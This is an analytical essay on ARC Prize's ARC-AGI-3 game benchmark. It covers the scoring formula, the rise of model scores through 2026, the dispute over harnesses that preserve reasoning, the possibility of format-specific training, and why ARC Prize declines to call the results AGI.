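In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, every puzzle comes with worked examples that show what a correct answer looks like. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, and the player gets no examples, rules or stated goal. At launch, the best language models scored below 1%. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97%.

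### How a game works

The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and the player moves in turns. In an invented game of the same style, the screen shows a blue square, a yellow dot, and a green patch behind a wall with a red bar across its only gap. The player has four unlabelled buttons, and tries each one to find that they move the blue square one cell up, down, left and right. The green patch looks like a destination, so the player steers the square to the gap, where the red bar stops it. When the square touches the yellow dot, the bar vanishes. The square reaches the patch and the second level begins, with two bars and a dot that opens one while closing the other.

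ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four things a player has to do. The player must explore, because the game reveals nothing until the player acts. It must build a model that predicts what a move will do. It must guess the goal, with hardly any feedback before the level ends. Then it must plan how to reach that goal, and change the plan if something unexpected happens. According to *Schema* (2026), successive levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles, so a player that forgot the first level would struggle on the second.

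ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The competition games run only on ARC Prize's servers, and competitors have to hand over their code. Lukas Donkers of ARC Prize told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that it keeps games secret so that every player, human or machine, meets a game for the first time.

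### Counting moves against people

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level it completes,

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the player took}}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the player takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Actions spent exploring count the same as actions spent carrying out a plan, but thinking time doesn't count. Chollet explained in a Hacker News comment that he adapted the formula from a standard robot-navigation measure to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. At launch, ARC Prize also planned to stop each model after five times the human number of actions, which is 50 in this example, so a player who needed 100 would not finish the level.

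Later levels carry more weight. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a player who beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, but that the score for a whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For example, if a game has five levels with weights of 1 to 5, a player who finishes only the first three has completed 6 of the 15 points of weight and can score at most 40%, however fast they were.

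Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes extra actions. A model that finished every level with three times as many actions as the baseline would score 11%. One that finished every level with 1.8 times as many would score about 30%, the same as a model that matched the baseline but completed only 30% of the levels by weight. A rise from 11% to 100% may therefore mean that a model that could already finish the games now needs a third as many actions.

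The human baseline has more than one published definition. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, written at the launch, defines it as the second-best result among ten first-time players, with no bonus for beating it. *ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the "upper-median best human action count" and includes a bonus for beating it. A result near the middle of the group is easier to match than the second-best, so the earliest published scores may not be strictly comparable with later ones.

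The testers were members of the public, not expert players. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they came to a centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. Chollet says there were about 500 of them and that many were unemployed or under-employed.

As with ARC-AGI-2, humans can solve 100% of the games as a group, but a typical person cannot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article from July, that humans reliably score above 90% is therefore probably wrong. The average can be this low even with a baseline near the median, because slow players lose more than fast players gain. If the baseline is 100 actions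 and two people take 50 and 200, they score 115% and 25%, for an average of 70%. Players who give up lower the average further. OpenAI had an interest in a low human average, but it used ARC Prize's own records.

### From under 1% to 100%

These are ARC Prize's scores for companies' models. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

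| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.26% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.25% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7% |
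| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | | 100% |

The scores for Opus 5 and Astra come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score for each of the last four models, apparently from the more favourable harness, so these scores are comparable to Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. The March scores are from the launch, and R&D World gives a higher one, 0.50%, for Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one effort setting before the model's release. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

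Smaller models are still far behind, including some that do well on the earlier puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. The squared formula exaggerates these gaps, but models that are good at inferring a rule from examples are evidently not always good at learning how a game works by playing it.

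ARC Prize also runs a competition on the private games, as part of a $2 million prize programme for 2026. It awarded the first mid-competition prize, $37,500, to a team from Tufa Labs for an open-source entry called The Duck (ARC Prize, 2026).

### Writing down the rules

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models of logical rules, and developed its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. In the invented game, such a model might consist of four rules for the buttons and a fifth rule that touching the dot removes the bar. A player with these rules can work out a whole route in its reasoning, where mistakes don't affect the game, and then carry it out.

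In the run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to R&D World. A player who uses half the baseline number of actions on a level earns the maximum score of 115% for that level. Astra almost certainly finished every level in the run that scored 99.9%. Its total shortfall across 55 games was about 5.5 percentage points of a single game's score, and failing the last level of one game would normally lose more than that.

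This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained model is a static database. Astra had to find out what each button did by playing, and it used what it found to plan later moves. Its training must have taught it how to do this, as with Lake and Baroni's network, but it had to get the facts about each hidden game from the game itself.

The written rules are less conclusive, because a model's written steps may not determine what it does, as Nadgir and colleagues' algebra experiment showed. Researchers could test whether Astra's notes guide its moves by replacing one of the rules with a false one and seeing whether Astra followed it, much as the taxi researchers gave their network a false location. Even without that test, it is hard to explain how a player with no usable model of these games could finish them in half the usual number of moves.

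Handling an unfamiliar situation also requires recognising that it is unfamiliar, but ARC-AGI-3 is a much less informative test of this. Every game is new, so the player never has to tell an unusual case from an ordinary one, which is what the sepsis model failed to do. The score also doesn't depend on whether the model can say how sure it is. The games do test a narrower ability, which is noticing when an assumed rule is wrong. For example, a player that assumes the dot still opens every bar on the second level has to see that it doesn't and revise the rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 recorded games, includes recovering from wrong assumptions and carrying lessons from one level to the next among the abilities the games require. Astra probably couldn't have played so efficiently if it had held on to wrong rules for long.

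Astra used few moves, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. That is more than the combined pay of two testers for an entire session.

### Is memory part of the player?

OpenAI published its complaint about the standard harness on 29 July, five days after Opus 5 took the lead. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to solve open problems in mathematics, and the company could not see why it did so badly at simple games. Its engineers, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, looked at the model's attempts and found two causes in the harness:

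- It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thoughts behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.
- It deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model also lost sight of its early moves.

They kept the reasoning instead and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

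The improvement is evidence that the model was learning as it played, since keeping a record of its earlier experience would be unlikely to triple the score if that experience were useless. Some of the gain may also have come from not having to remake lost plans. A model that plans twenty moves but loses the plan after the first move has to work it out again. OpenAI's post doesn't separate the two effects.

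ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to compare companies fairly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize bars custom-made harnesses but allows general settings of a company's programming interface. The argument then narrowed to whether ARC Prize had been using an older style of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

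By September, ARC Prize was testing with both. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Provider Adapter harness as one that preserves reasoning and compacts longer conversations, which are the two changes OpenAI had made. The choice of harness made an enormous difference to Astra, especially when the model reasoned less:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
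|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More effort lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves and so made fewer calls to the model. It also raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness, but barely changed it with the Provider Adapter. Perhaps the extra thinking mostly made up for the thoughts that the standard harness had discarded.

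The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the result that the benchmark supports. That figure is better for comparing Astra with earlier models, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were also tested with the standard harness, scoring 7.8% and 30.2%. But the headline gives the harness too much credit. The two kinds of memory helped both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra scored far higher with them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same memory in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, where it had scored higher than on the hidden ones with the standard harness.

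I think a model's memory of its own reasoning should count as part of the system being tested, not as outside help. The people who set the human baseline could remember why they made their last move. OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its products, so the standard harness tests them under conditions that OpenAI's customers rarely encounter.

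ARC Prize still has a reason to publish both figures. Anyone can read the notes that a model keeps under the standard harness, but the Provider Adapter carries the reasoning in a form that outsiders can't inspect, so they have to trust that it contains only what the model worked out during the game.

### A harness that knew the answer

ARC Prize set out to exclude help designed for a particular game. In tests with Duke University before the launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness hand-built for that game. With the same harness, it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness contained what its builders had learned about the first game, so they deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%.

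Testing the harness on games its designers have not seen is a practical way to tell memory from outside help. The Provider Adapter passes that test, because Astra used it on hidden games. Its software stores and retrieves the record but contains no information about what a yellow dot does.

Results from other harnesses are harder to judge. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a software vendor reports that Opus 5 completed every level with the vendor's general-purpose harness. The model's official score was 30.2%. If the report is right, Opus 5 was capable of much more than ARC Prize had measured. But outside developers normally have access only to the public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* does not accept scores on those as a valid measure of progress because people can tune a system to them. ARC Prize lists such self-reported results on a separate community leaderboard.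 It expects the best ideas from these harnesses to be built into the models eventually, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

ARC Prize also argued from the Duke test that, since Opus 4.6 could do well on one game, reading the grid was not what held it back on others. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It rebuilt the logic of five public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The copies were not exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial. Still, part of the gap between people and the early models may have come from having to reason about pictures rather than from being unable to discover rules.

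### Practice on the same kind of game

Opus 4.6 and the other models tested in March came out before the games did, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and did not explain the improvement. The company could have paid people to label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, and then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and the discovery of rules. There is no evidence that it trained on the hidden games themselves, and it would not have needed to do so to raise the score.

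The best check is a test that the developers could not have prepared for. Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, an open model, and did worse when the games combined rules in unfamiliar ways. If its lead on ARC-AGI-3 had come entirely from a general ability to learn new games, it should have led on Witness too.

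This makes it likely that some of Opus 5's gain was specific to the format, but how much is unclear. Witness is one person's test, and other researchers can't check it because it is kept secret to prevent companies from training on it. The two benchmarks may also reward different things. ARC-AGI-3 gives a large bonus for using few moves, so a model that had become more careful with its moves could score much higher there without solving any more Witness puzzles. The trouble with new combinations is more informative, because the SCAN networks had the same weakness.

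No Witness score is known for Astra, so nobody can say whether it would show the same pattern. Astra came out more than five months after the games, which left ample time to train it on similar ones, and the July post shows that people at OpenAI had studied the public set closely. Astra is unlikely to have remembered solutions to the hidden games, but it could still have practised on thousands of other games with doors, switches and moving blocks. Google and Anthropic reached similar scores within ten weeks, which could mean either that all three companies improved their models generally or that they trained for the same famous test.

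Outside the benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training cutoff. However, the game is a sequel to one that players have discussed online for years, and it includes explanations of its rules. This makes it more familiar than the ARC-AGI-3 games, which have unlabelled controls and no instructions.

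Practising on similar games beforehand would not be cheating, since people who play one of these games have usually played others, and everyone has spent years finding out what unfamiliar objects do. But unlike Chollet's 2019 formula, the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the experience a player gains within the game. A model trained on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen a game, if both made the same moves, although by Chollet's definition the second would be far more intelligent.

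### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the benchmark. It quotes ARC Prize as saying that Astra has effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and represents a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reported.

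The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses its tests to find tasks that people still learn more easily than machines do. When a model scores 100%, the test's games no longer include such tasks, but there may be many elsewhere.

These games are also bounded and deterministic. R&D World reports that this is ARC Prize's reason why scoring near the maximum on them would not prove AGI. The screen shows a limited world, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who touches the yellow dot once and sees the bar vanish has learned a rule it can rely on. A doctor learns much less from seeing one patient recover after taking a drug, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

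Mistakes in these games also do little harm. An unnecessary move lowers efficiency only slightly, so trying each button to see what happens is a sensible way to start. A driverless taxi at a flooded street can't experiment like that. It has to use what it has already learned to decide whether to go on, stop or call for help, and ARC-AGI-3 was not designed to measure that ability.

At the launch in March, ARC Prize planned to release a new version every year, up to a fifth version (TBPN Digest, *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3*, 2026, summarising an interview with Knoop). The next version will have to include tasks that people can still learn faster than Astra and its successors.
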